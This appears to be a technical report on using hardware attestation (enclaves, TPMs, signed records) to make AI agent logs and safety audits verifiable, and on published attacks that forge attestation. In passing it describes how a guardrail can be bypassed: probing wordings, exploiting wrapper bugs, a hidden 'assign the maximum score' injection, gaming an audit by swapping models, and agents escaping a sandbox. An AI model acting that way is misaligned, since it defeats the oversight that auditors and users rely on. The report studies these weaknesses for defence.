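Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run as a bot in messaging services, and ran it in an AWS Nitro enclave. The agent can reach a language model only through a local server inside the enclave, so the guardrail receives every input, tool call and output. To test verification, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 trials and the reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch these changes, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation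 works.

Guardrail checks and replies took 25 to 38 percent longer in the enclave than outside it, because of encryption and the proxies that carry the enclave's network traffic. In one set of tests, the average reply took 2.8 seconds in the enclave and 2.1 seconds outside it. Making a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The times varied a lot from reply to reply and all depended on outside model services, so the percentages are rough.

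The enclave also needed a larger machine, because its whole software environment has to fit in memory. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small one that can run OpenClaw without an enclave. Over a year of continuous use, that is about $1,700 instead of $90. The ratio is high mostly because the small machine is so cheap, and an operator who already rents a larger server would see a much smaller increase.

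### Why a guardrail proof is no proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety, partly because an unsafe message that the guardrail misses could still come with a valid report. Their content-safety guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On a public collection of chat messages, it caught 54 percent of the unsafe ones, and 59 percent of the messages it flagged were actually unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56.

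The 200-euro rule doesn't have this problem, because it only compares two numbers. But if the shop added a guardrail that tries to recognise dishonest complaints, the auditor would need to know the guardrail's error rate as well as its measurement.

Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also test wordings against it in private until one gets through. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might exploit a bug in the wrapper and bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting what the developer loads later to text instructions that cannot execute.

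In the experiments, the language models ran outside the enclave. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an API, and Llama Guard 3 ran behind another company's API. The report therefore shows that the wrapper requested a safety verdict and handled the answer according to its public code, but it can't show which model produced the verdict. The wrapper can verify that it has connected to the right company's server, but the user has to trust that company with what happens there.

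The demonstration on the messaging service Telegram provides weaker proof than the main design. The agent requests a report by calling a tool with its intended reply as the argument, and the hash leaves out the user's message. The report therefore doesn't show which question a reply such as "Yes, we will refund that" answered. The agent also seems to write its reply twice, once for the report and once for the chat. In the paper's sample conversation, the visible reply advises against investing "the entire $20,000", while the attested one begins "No. Do not put the whole". This may be a slip in the figure, but a user who hashed the visible reply would get a mismatch. It would be safer for the wrapper, rather than the agent, to copy the text.

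### Microsoft's hardware-key requirement

Generating a new attestation report for every reply is practical for a chatbot, but for a long log it is simpler to sign each entry with an attested key. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* defines three levels for software that controls agents, and the highest requires such a hardware-protected key.

The lowest level, Baseline, requires a hash-chained log and a program that intercepts every tool call before it runs. If the policy check fails with an error, the program must refuse the action. Standard adds a cryptographic identity for each agent, whose signing key must never leave the agent's process. Advanced is for cases where a regulator or business partner cannot trust the operator. Its rule A-3 requires the signing key to be sealed in AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX or a TPM, so keys protected only by software do not qualify.

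The choice among these three matters a lot to the auditor. A TPM can prevent the shop from copying the key, but it normally signs whatever the authorised software sends it. A shop that controls this software could have the TPM sign a false version of e4. A TPM can restrict a key to machines that have started particular software, but Microsoft's wording of rule A-3 does not require this. In a confidential virtual machine, the log program can hold the key and sign only the entries it has written.

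A company that claims the Advanced level runs the conformance tests itself and has to supply a hardware measurement, a sample of its log and evidence that the key never left the hardware. The measurement may come from a staging run, before the software goes into service, so the auditor would still need a report from the machine that issued the refunds. Microsoft lists only one implementation at this level, its own Python toolkit, and the four it lists from other organisations are all at lower levels.

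### A TRACE record, field by field

Microsoft recommends combining the Advanced level with TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification for signed records about AI agents. A TRACE record is meant to show which model an agent used, what hardware it ran on, which policy applied and which tool calls it made. PyPI's *TRACE* (2026), the project's page in the public repository for Python software, contains a sample record for a payments agent. The sample's main fields are as follows.

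| Field | Contents of the sample | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a version and a hash of its weights | Only Anthropic can check the weights |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP, a measurement and a link to an AMD server | Anyone with the attestation report and a trusted reference value |
| Policy | A hash of the policy files, their version and the mode "enforce" | Anyone with the files can check the hash |
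| Tool transcript | A hash of the transcript and the number of calls, three | Anyone with the transcript |
| Appraisal | The verdict "affirming", the verifier's address and its policy | Anyone who trusts the verifier, or can repeat its check |
| Transparency entry | A link to an entry in the project's public register | Anyone who can query the register |

The sample's runtime field gives a measurement, but the sample has no field for the signed attestation report that the measurement should come from. The auditor needs that report to confirm that the key behind the record belongs to an enclave with this measurement. The AMD server's certificates for AMD chips help verify the report's signature, but the auditor still has to get the expected measurement from a reviewed version of the program. A separate field on how the developer built the software could help match the program to its source.

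If the shop gives the auditor its refund policy files, the auditor can hash them, compare the result with the policy hash in the record, and read whether the limit was 200 or 1,000 euros. The mode "enforce" presumably means that the program blocked forbidden actions instead of only recording them. The hash can't confirm that, so the auditor has to rely on the measured code.

For the refund log, the tool transcript would contain two calls, the order lookup and the 180-euro refund. If the 950-euro refund had gone through the same program, the count would be three, and the shop could not remove that call without changing the transcript's hash. If an employee had paid the 950 euros through another system, the count would still be two. An auditor who receives only the hash and the count learns nothing about the amounts.

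IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026), a draft standard for reporting a verifier's conclusions, defines "affirming" as one of several trust levels. The verifier assigns these levels according to its own policy, so the auditor should find out what that policy requires. An auditor who doesn't trust the verifier can repeat the check with the original attestation report.

The transparency entry is a better source for the date than the record's own issue time, which the signer supplies. In the sample, the issue time decodes to June 2025, but the entry's label gives June 2026. The mismatch is surely a mistake in an illustration, but a signature over the record would still verify, so an auditor should compare the two dates.

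The hash of the model's weights is the hardest field to justify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a hash of them would identify the model exactly. But the sample names a Claude model, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. A customer's enclave only sends requests to a remote service and receives text, so neither the enclave nor the auditor can hash the weights. If the shop ran an open-weight model in its own enclave, the log program could hash the weights file while loading it, and the auditor could download the same model and compute the same hash.

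If Anthropic published the hash, the auditor could confirm that the record contains the published value, but the shop's program would only have copied it. To show that a model with those weights wrote a given answer, Anthropic would have to attest its own servers and bind the attestation report to the answer. Without that, the hash looks like evidence but proves no more than the model's name does. The project's PyPI page describes every field as "independently verifiable", but the page's own example contradicts this.

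### TRACE's status and its backers

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), they presented it in June 2026, and the Linux Foundation announced on 25 August that it would take over governance. Version 0.1 is a developer preview, and its format may still change in ways that break existing software. It supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100, but not AWS Nitro.

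It is unclear who will lead the technical work. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026) names an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, as its host. Infosecurity Magazine reported the same, then corrected its article because the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the group from their statements. Both outlets also report nearly 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so this figure is a poor measure of how many companies produce TRACE records.

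OPAQUE, AMD and Intel would all profit if regulators or large customers demanded hardware-attested records. OPAQUE also has its own entry on the list of supported platforms, with a note to contact the maintainers. These interests don't make the format bad, and anyone may read and implement the specification, but they are a good reason to compare the marketing with the documentation. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that with TRACE in general use, people could prove what AI agents "actually did". But the documentation lists several limits, which Mboizi (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*. TRACE does not protect an enclave against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing, and it does not record a model's chain of thought. A record also doesn't prove that a decision was correct, safe or legal.

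OPAQUE cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to adopt TRACE. A TRACE record might have given investigators better evidence of which sandbox settings OpenAI had loaded. But the agents broke out of their environment, and a program that records tool calls would have missed anything they did outside those calls.

### Attesting a safety test

Attestation can also show that a model was tested before deployment. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for a model company and an auditor who do not trust each other. The company won't share its weights, and the auditor won't share the test questions because the company could train the model to pass them.

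The company and the auditor therefore use an enclave. It generates a key pair and attests the public key, so each party can check the enclave's program before encrypting anything for it. The company then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and releases a single overall result R. Its attestation report binds R to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and goes into a transparency log.

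A company could pass this test with a careful model and then serve its customers a different one. To prevent this, customers also reach the model through an enclave, which loads only weights whose hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a report that binds the model, the customer's prompt, the answer and R. The weights hash in the TRACE sample would become meaningful if the model's provider did something similar.

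For the refund agent, the auditor might write 500 messages from customers who are not entitled to refunds and measure how often the model recommends paying them. A good score would make the model a more reasonable choice for the shop, but it would not show whether the agent paid out 950 euros on a particular afternoon.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype in AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open-weight model. Because the enclave could not use a GPU and had little memory, they stored the weights at lower precision. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

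| | Enclave, CPU | No enclave, same number of CPU cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Dollars per 100,000 tokens | 5.80 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was only about 10 percent slower than an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger machine. The paper's introduction and conclusion give the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, which is too low because that ratio is for an ordinary CPU. By the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the gap comes from running a language model on a CPU at all, and the researchers expected that a GPU with confidential mode could reduce the overhead to about five times.

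### What GPU confidential mode costs

Newer measurements show far less overhead than that estimate. In confidential mode, the processor and the GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, and systems with several GPUs can also encrypt the traffic between GPUs. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput (tokens produced per second) on NVIDIA's H100. The loss shrank with larger inputs and with larger batches, the groups of requests that the GPU processes together. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200.

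In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger slowdown on a rented Google Cloud machine. In confidential mode, the first token took 22 percent longer to arrive with a 7-billion-parameter model and 28 percent longer with a 30-billion-parameter model. Throughput fell by about 15 and 17 percent relative to normal operation. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it calculates them relative to the slower, confidential speed. The larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity as a starting point.

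*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for large models. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, used a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. With well-tuned software, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 percent of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3 percent on eight. A small model on a single GPU lost 34 to 39 percent with the software as shipped.

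Asad and Grunseid traced much of the avoidable slowdown to the commands the processor sends to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because the command channel is encrypted. A common inference program sent about 185 commands per step of text generation, which added over 2 milliseconds to each step. Bundling the commands into one prepared sequence removes most of this delay. Another large slowdown comes from the GPU waiting for each new token to be copied back to the processor, and a software patch lets the GPU keep working during the copy.

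An agent may not get the best of these results, because it often sends the model a long history of messages and tool results and gets back a short tool call. In one series of tests on eight GPUs, the loss was about 14 percent for replies of 256 tokens and a few percent for replies of 2,048. For short replies to long inputs, the loss also depends on how the operator divides the model among the GPUs. One arrangement lost 14.5 percent with inputs of about 32,000 tokens, while another, with a 397-billion-parameter model, lost 1.9 percent.

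Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to attest or to start a confidential virtual machine. A busy service that attests once and runs for days can spread that time over many requests, but one that starts a new enclave for every customer incurs it each time. A service that uses an outside model and runs only its log program in an enclave avoids GPU overhead.

### Attesting one decision

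A public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications wants to hide the scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model, but rejected applicants may want evidence that the agency applied the rules it announced. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, by Kemal Bicakci, proposes an attested record for each application.

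The agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software in a transparency log, so it can't quietly change the list after seeing the applications. For each application, the enclave then produces a bundle containing the model's assessment, the attestation report, a timestamp from an outside authority, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full model input and the output. It signs the bundle with a key generated inside the enclave.

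An applicant can hash their own file and check that it matches the first hash. An outside auditor can compare the measurement with the published list without seeing the scoring rules. Both can confirm that nobody altered the assessment after it left the enclave.

The cleaning step guards against applicants who hide an instruction such as "assign the maximum score" in white text on a white page. The software removes hidden text and notes anything suspicious in a report that becomes part of the bundle. But this step runs outside the enclave. If the agency dropped an important paragraph while cleaning the file, the two hashes would still be correct for the original and the damaged version, so the auditor would have to repeat the cleaning to discover the loss.

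The bundle covers the model's advice, and a human panel makes and records the funding decision separately. Bicakci says attestation can't show that the model is unbiased or that the scoring rules are sensible. His paper describes an architecture but includes no prototype and no measurements of speed or cost.

The agency might also run the same application several times and keep the bundle it liked, since language models can give different scores to the same text and every run would produce a genuine bundle. To prevent this, the enclave could register each run before it starts. An unexplained gap in the register would then show that the agency had discarded a result.

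### From single results to a running log

An audit or a grant assessment has a beginning and an end. Someone chooses the program and the input, the enclave produces a result, and one report can cover all of it. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, each user session starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory. A reader who expects a result notices if it never arrives.

The refund agent may run for months, and each of its actions can depend on earlier messages and on what other systems return. Nobody can predict how many refunds it will make, so the auditor can't tell from the number of records that the 950-euro refund is missing. The shop will also update and restart the log program, so a single report can't cover the whole log.

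Jin and colleagues' system attests each reply separately and doesn't link the reports. The shop could therefore withhold the report for an embarrassing reply, and the auditor couldn't tell from the other reports that one was missing. In the Telegram version, many replies would have no report, because the agent makes one only when a user asks or it judges the question important enough.

TRACE is closer to a running log because one record can cover several tool calls. But the sample record has no sequence number or hash of the previous record, so the shop could omit a whole record and the rest would still verify. The auditor could look for the missing record in the public register if the shop had registered it and the register could list every entry for that agent.

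IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), the February version of the draft by Birkholz and colleagues, describes a format that covers whole conversations and is meant to include attested evidence of how they were recorded. For the refund agent, the most practical arrangement would probably combine such a format with a log program in an enclave. The program would attest its signing key at each start and register every new chain value before allowing the next refund. An ordinary signature takes well under a millisecond, so the 98 milliseconds for a report would matter only at startup. Waiting for the register's receipt would probably delay each refund more than the enclave would.

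## How attestation has failed, and the repairs proposed

An attested refund log is reliable only if its attestation key stays secret. Researchers have extracted such keys, or the secrets used to derive them, from Intel and AMD server processors. In other published attacks, the key stays secret, but the attacker changes the attested program or directs the auditor to the wrong copy of it.

### Keys from fully updated Intel machines

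Current Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory traffic can't decrypt it directly, but can see when a value recurs and match it with known values. In the 2025 paper *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this weakness to extract secret keys. They call deterministic encryption a step back from Intel's older design for client processors. Intel made the change to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

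The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. The attacker inserts a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot, and records the data passing through it. Earlier research put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and say a hobbyist could do the same.

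They obtained the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys. The machine's firmware was fully patched, and Intel gave it its most trusted status, "UpToDate". With this key they could certify attestation keys of their own making. They could then sign any report for TDX or for SGX, Intel's older enclaves for single programs, on any computer and without an enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post whose author works for a blockchain company that uses TEEs, adds that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as "UpToDate".

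The shop could therefore claim that the approved log program had produced `h_5` on patched firmware with debugging off. The auditor's nonce wouldn't expose the forgery, because a shop with the key can put the nonce into a false report as soon as it arrives.

The same key undermines evidence about GPUs, because Intel's signature ties a GPU's report to the machine. Chuang and colleagues passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model service that passed NVIDIA's checks with no TEE protection. A shop could read all its customers' messages and use this method to claim that nobody can read them.

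On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. These processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device on the memory bus. The researchers did not extract AMD's attestation key, but the result is nearly as bad for an audit log, because the log program keeps its own signing key in the virtual machine's memory. The attestation report would be genuine, and the shop could still use the extracted key to sign a second version of e4 on another machine.

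Intel and AMD both replied on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and says the research doesn't change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors, so machines that use them will remain vulnerable for as long as they run.

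### How old AMD firmware can pose as new

An auditor can rely on the firmware version an AMD machine reports only if old firmware cannot sign as new firmware. AMD uses a chain of hashes to ensure this.

Each chip has a secret root seed, and firmware versions run from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip takes the root seed as `k_255` and computes

`k_(v-1) = H(k_v)`

Firmware of version v receives only `k_v`, from which the signing key derives. `k_8` is 247 hashes from the root, and `k_5` is 250. Version 8 firmware can compute `k_5` by hashing `k_8` three more times, but version 5 firmware can't compute `k_8` from `k_5`, because nobody can reverse H. Even an attacker with full control of version 5 therefore can't sign a report as version 8. AMD's earlier confidential virtual machines had one fixed key for all versions, so an attacker who broke any old version could sign for every later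 one.

All of this depends on the root seed staying secret. Shen and Qin extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026). With `k_255`, an attacker can compute the key for every version and sign a report that falsely shows the latest patches as installed.

Shen and Qin combined two weaknesses. A flaw in how the chip loads its firmware, which AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021, let them run their own code on the security processor. From there they could recover the seed, because AMD had protected the fuses storing it against reading but not properly against writing. An attacker needs administrator rights on the host and a way to replace the machine's firmware, which a server's remote management interface can provide. SEV-SNP is meant to withstand this kind of attacker, and the attack doesn't require opening the case, so AMD can't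 exclude it as a physical attack.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (12 May 2026) calls the first step a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it is impossible on modern firmware. AMD told the researchers that it saw no need to act on the flaw in the fuses, because an attacker has to exploit the firmware flaw first.

The attacker can choose which firmware to load, which neither reply takes into account. The code that loads the firmware is permanently built into the chip and, according to Shen and Qin, has no protection against loading an older version. AMD relied on the version-dependent key to reveal when this had happened, but an attacker with the seed can forge that key. A Milan report that shows the latest version number is therefore no longer good evidence that the machine runs the latest firmware.

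Shen and Qin tested one processor model and claim the result only for the Milan generation, so an auditor can respond by refusing all reports from Milan chips. Waiting is a poor alternative because they have published the source code of the whole attack. A shop with its own Milan server could use it to repeat the attack, and then show the auditor a report with the approved measurement m and any firmware version the auditor demands.

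### Attacks that leave the attestation key alone

Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, also uses an interposer, but it manipulates addresses instead of only recording traffic. It makes several addresses point to the same memory, so an attacker can reach protected data by a route the processor doesn't guard. It breaks both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, according to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*. It evades checks for duplicate addresses that run only when the machine starts. According to Shen and Qin, attacks of this type can give direct read and write access. A shop could then interfere with the log program while it runs and still present a genuine report about the program as it was at launch.

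SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* notes that Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, work only on older DDR4 memory, and that Intel and AMD responded to both by pointing to their threat models.

An attacker who controls the host may be able to take over a confidential virtual machine without touching the hardware. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain small programs that the operating system runs. Shen and Qin report that other researchers used such programs in 2025 to run their own code in the kernel of a confidential virtual machine, because the launch measurement doesn't cover the tables. The auditor would see a genuine report with the right m even though the host controlled the log program's operating system. According to the forum post on permissionless TEEs, Intel's virtual firmware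 can record the tables in a run-time register. But Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for them, so the auditor has nothing to compare the register with.

Researchers have also found weaknesses in attested TLS. TLS encrypts web connections, and attested TLS adds an attestation report so that the client can check that the connection ends in the right enclave. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two attacks on it. Both require the attacker to be between the client and the enclave on the network, or to control where connections go.

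In a diversion attack, two enclaves with identical measurements run on different machines, and the attacker steers the client to the wrong one. Both enclaves run the same honest program, so a customer who only wants privacy might not mind. But the shop could show the auditor a second copy of the log program that never handled the 950 euros, unless the program registers every chain value with a transparency log.

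In a relay attack, the attacker connects to the genuine enclave and reuses the evidence it receives there in its own connection with the client. It can then read the traffic on both connections. Sakurai argues that this works only against designs that tie the report loosely to the connection, for instance through a nonce alone. If the report also covers the server's certificate, the attacker would have to steal a private key as well. A successful relay could expose customers' messages while the auditor downloads the log, but it couldn't change e4, because the log program has already signed it.

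*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a blog post by the confidential-computing software vendor Anjuna, reports that the researcher behind these findings recommends attesting after the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The attestation report can then cover the finished connection. This protects against relays but not diversion, because the second copy of the program can also produce a valid report after the handshake.

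### When the operator owns the machine

The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks makes sense for the customers they had in mind. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the party that runs the chip, such as a cloud company, from the vendor that secures it and the customer whose data it processes. A bank that rents a confidential virtual machine has no reason to attack its own data, and its contract is with a cloud company that guards its buildings and would lose a lot of business if its staff attacked customers' machines.

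With an audit record, the customer is the shop, the party the auditor suspects. If the log runs on the shop's own server, the shop can open the server's case at any time, and Intel and AMD do not promise protection against an owner who does this.

According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), vendors use encrypted memory to protect against passive physical attacks, such as reading the contents of a removed memory module, but do not try to protect against active tampering, such as the use of interposers. The attestation report contains no evidence that the machine is somewhere that prevents such tampering. *Mind the Gap*, a blog post from Flashbots, where most of these researchers work, notes that the report looks identical whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage.

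Using somebody else's data centre is therefore not enough by itself. The shop could rent a cloud machine, tell the auditor about it, and sign the refund log with a key from a server it bought second-hand. It could even match the cloud machine's launch measurement. According to the forum post, Google publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines boot with, and anyone can run it at home. The resulting TDX report would not show that Google had no part in it.

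*Attestable Audit* (2026) considers a related system in which one enclave builds secret software and another audits it. It says that the system's security guarantees formally hold whoever hosts the machine, but that cheap physical attacks weaken this assumption. It recommends a neutral host with no incentive to forge certificates or steal the developer's code, and names cloud companies as natural candidates. This recommendation is sensible for the refund log too, as long as the auditor can verify who the host is.

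### What a stolen key does to the refund log

Suppose the shop extracts the attestation key from its own Intel server on 10 March, and Intel revokes the key on 1 June. Between those dates the shop can invent records at will, and they will all pass the auditor's checks.

It can also invent old ones. In May, the shop might write a log for 5 February in which the coat refund was 80 euros, create a new signing key for it, and forge a report that attests the key. It can enter any date, and epoch identifiers wouldn't stop this, because by then the February values are public and the shop can copy them into its entries. The auditor needs evidence from an outside party that the entries already existed in February. A report that the auditor requested in February and kept would be enough. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from a transparency log.

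| What the shop presents in June | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| A log and report, both registered on 5 February | They existed before the theft, so nobody forged them with the stolen key |
| A log registered on 5 February, with a report that nobody registered | The entries are old, but the shop may have forged the report later |
| A log and report, both registered on 20 April | They may be honest or forged, and no check on them can tell |
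| A log dated 5 February that nobody registered | The shop may have written all of it in May |

Registering the log without its attestation report is an easy mistake to make. The shop could have kept a dishonest log on an ordinary computer in February and registered its `h_5`. After stealing the key, it could forge a report that attributes this `h_5` to the approved program. The shop should therefore register a hash that covers both the attestation report and the chain value. If the log program signs entries with an attested key, the report about that key must be registered before the entries.

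The table also depends on the auditor knowing the date of the theft, which is unlikely. An interposer that only records traffic leaves no trace in the log, and the machine continues to work normally. Revocation happens after someone has discovered the theft or the forger has published the key, so the revocation date gives little indication of when the theft took place. If a shop extracts a key and keeps quiet, the key may never be revoked. For a server on the shop's own premises, a cautious auditor would assume that the shop could have taken the key on the day of delivery, which leaves no safe period.

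Rejecting everything signed under a revoked key would discard honest records too. It would also let a dishonest shop disown a genuine record of the unapproved 950 euros: the shop could leak its own key, wait for the revocation and claim the record was forged. Early registration weakens this excuse, because the shop would have to claim that a thief had forged evidence against it before anyone knew the key was missing.

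The vendor's certificate ties each key to a particular chip, so a forger can't use a key from the shop's server to sign as a chip in Google's data centre. An auditor who knows which chips are acceptable can therefore reject signatures made with a key stolen from any other chip. Most of the proposed repairs rely on this link between key and chip.

### Firmware updates and revocation

The vendor fixes ordinary software flaws by publishing an update, and the auditor then stops accepting older versions. AMD published such an update for a flaw that could let a host's administrator load malicious microcode, the internal instructions that a processor receives through updates. Once the operator installs it, a confidential virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that the fix is active. The auditor has to trust the vendor to find flaws, fix them properly and withdraw approval from machines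 that lack the fix.

A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk records that in 2022 some vulnerable Intel platforms still had trusted attestation status months after their flaws were disclosed. An auditor who relied only on the vendor's status would have accepted reports from them. Setting a minimum version as soon as a flaw becomes public is safer, though this may shut out honest operators who are slow to update.

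Vendors sometimes fix physical weaknesses even when their threat models exclude physical attacks, but nobody can count on them to do so. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needs physical access and might let someone run code on the security processor. AMD says the attack is outside its threat model, but released firmware to mitigate it for several processor generations on 2 December 2025.

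Neither TEE.fail nor the Milan attack has such a fix, because deterministic encryption is built into the processor's circuits. Sakurai explains that Intel's older client design resisted this class of attack because its encryption changed with every write, but that Intel discontinued the design, partly for performance reasons. As of 2026, he considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

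Raising the version number doesn't help on Milan, because an attacker with the root seed can sign as any version. Shen and Qin propose write-protecting the fuses in future hardware. They also suggest mixing a hash of the firmware into the key, so that malicious firmware would get the wrong key. That change would prevent AMD from attesting after a deliberate return to older firmware and from shipping several firmware releases under one version number.

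### Evidence of where the machine stands

If nobody can fix the chip, the auditor can ask for evidence that a forger has no access to it. The simplest method is a list of approved processors. Intel's certificates and AMD's reports identify the individual chip, so a cloud company could publish the identifiers of the chips in its buildings, and the auditor would accept reports only from those chips. Sakurai attributes this idea to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), a position paper that predates TEE.fail and argues that users have to trust the physical host.

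The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains such a list. According to Sakurai, several independent organisations keep a signed, append-only register of which chip is at which location. Members may have to witness a machine in person or fit it with tamper-evident radio tags, and a new entry needs a majority vote. No single company can add its own site to the list alone, but the procedure is expensive for every machine.

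Sakurai's TEE Anchor replaces the shared list with certificates. An organisation reads the chip identifier from each of its machines and signs it with its own key. The auditor performs the normal attestation checks, then compares the identifier in the attestation evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke that machine's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX. His prototype also supports AMD SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent, but he tested the Arm version in emulation because no production hardware existed.

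Intel has its own version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, which covers only Intel machines. Each machine generates an identifier at its first start and includes it in its attestation evidence, and the owner signs a statement about that identifier. When the owner sells the machine, a factory reset creates a new identifier, so the old endorsement no longer matches. Flashbots points out that this depends on the owner keeping an accurate inventory. The forum post described the tooling as unreleased, but Sakurai, writing in September 2026, says Intel now ships it with its attestation software.

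Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which uses a TPM as a second source of evidence. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key, and the confidential virtual machine puts a hash of that key into its own attestation report. The auditor sends a nonce to both the TPM and the virtual machine and checks that their startup measurements match. On rented physical servers, the TPM also provides evidence about the host's own software, which the other repairs do not. The prototype runs on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the run-time registers that the comparison needs.

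This design assumes that the processor's attestation key has not been compromised. A forger with a stolen Intel key can write any value into a report, including the hash that is supposed to tie the processor to the TPM. None of the protocol's four steps, as Flashbots describes them, would rule this out, so the auditor should also check the chip identifier against the provider's list. Sakurai also objects that TPMs have had flaws of their own and take 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a signed statement. The delay hardly matters for a log program that attests only when it starts.

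| Repair | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|
| Firmware updates and revocation | The chip vendor, to find flaws, fix them and withdraw approval in time |
| A provider's list of processors | The provider, to list only chips in its own buildings and keep intruders out |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A majority of the members, and the data centres they have inspected |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that signs the certificates, and its physical security |
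| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner, its inventory and its resets, and Intel |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, the TPM's maker and the chip vendor |

All but the first of these repairs require the auditor to rely on another party's honesty. Flashbots replies that anyone who used a cloud TEE already relied implicitly on the data centre, and that a named company is easier to hold to account. This is a good argument if the named company is independent of the shop. But TEE Anchor and Intel's endorsements let any organisation, including the shop, sign for its own machines. The shop could issue a valid certificate for a server in its back office, and the auditor would learn nothing from it about tampering.

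The large clouds differ in whether they offer proof that a machine runs in their cloud. According to the forum post, Microsoft's Azure provides a certificate showing that a virtual machine runs in Azure, but makes it hard to verify what runs underneath the customer's software. Google had no such certificate for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines when the post was written, though work on one was reportedly under way. Every valid Nitro document already points to AWS, but according to the post, Nitro lacks the hardware memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's designs and wouldn't protect against an AWS employee with physical access. Sakurai describes another option for AMD machines, in which AMD can issue a cloud company its own attestation key, so that the report shows which company's machine signed it.

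A secure location also doesn't protect a chip from remote attacks. The Milan attack needs administrator rights and access to the firmware, and a cloud company's staff have both without going near the machine, so a guarded building doesn't give an auditor grounds to accept a Milan chip. A provider that rents out whole physical servers would also have to make sure that customers can't replace the firmware.

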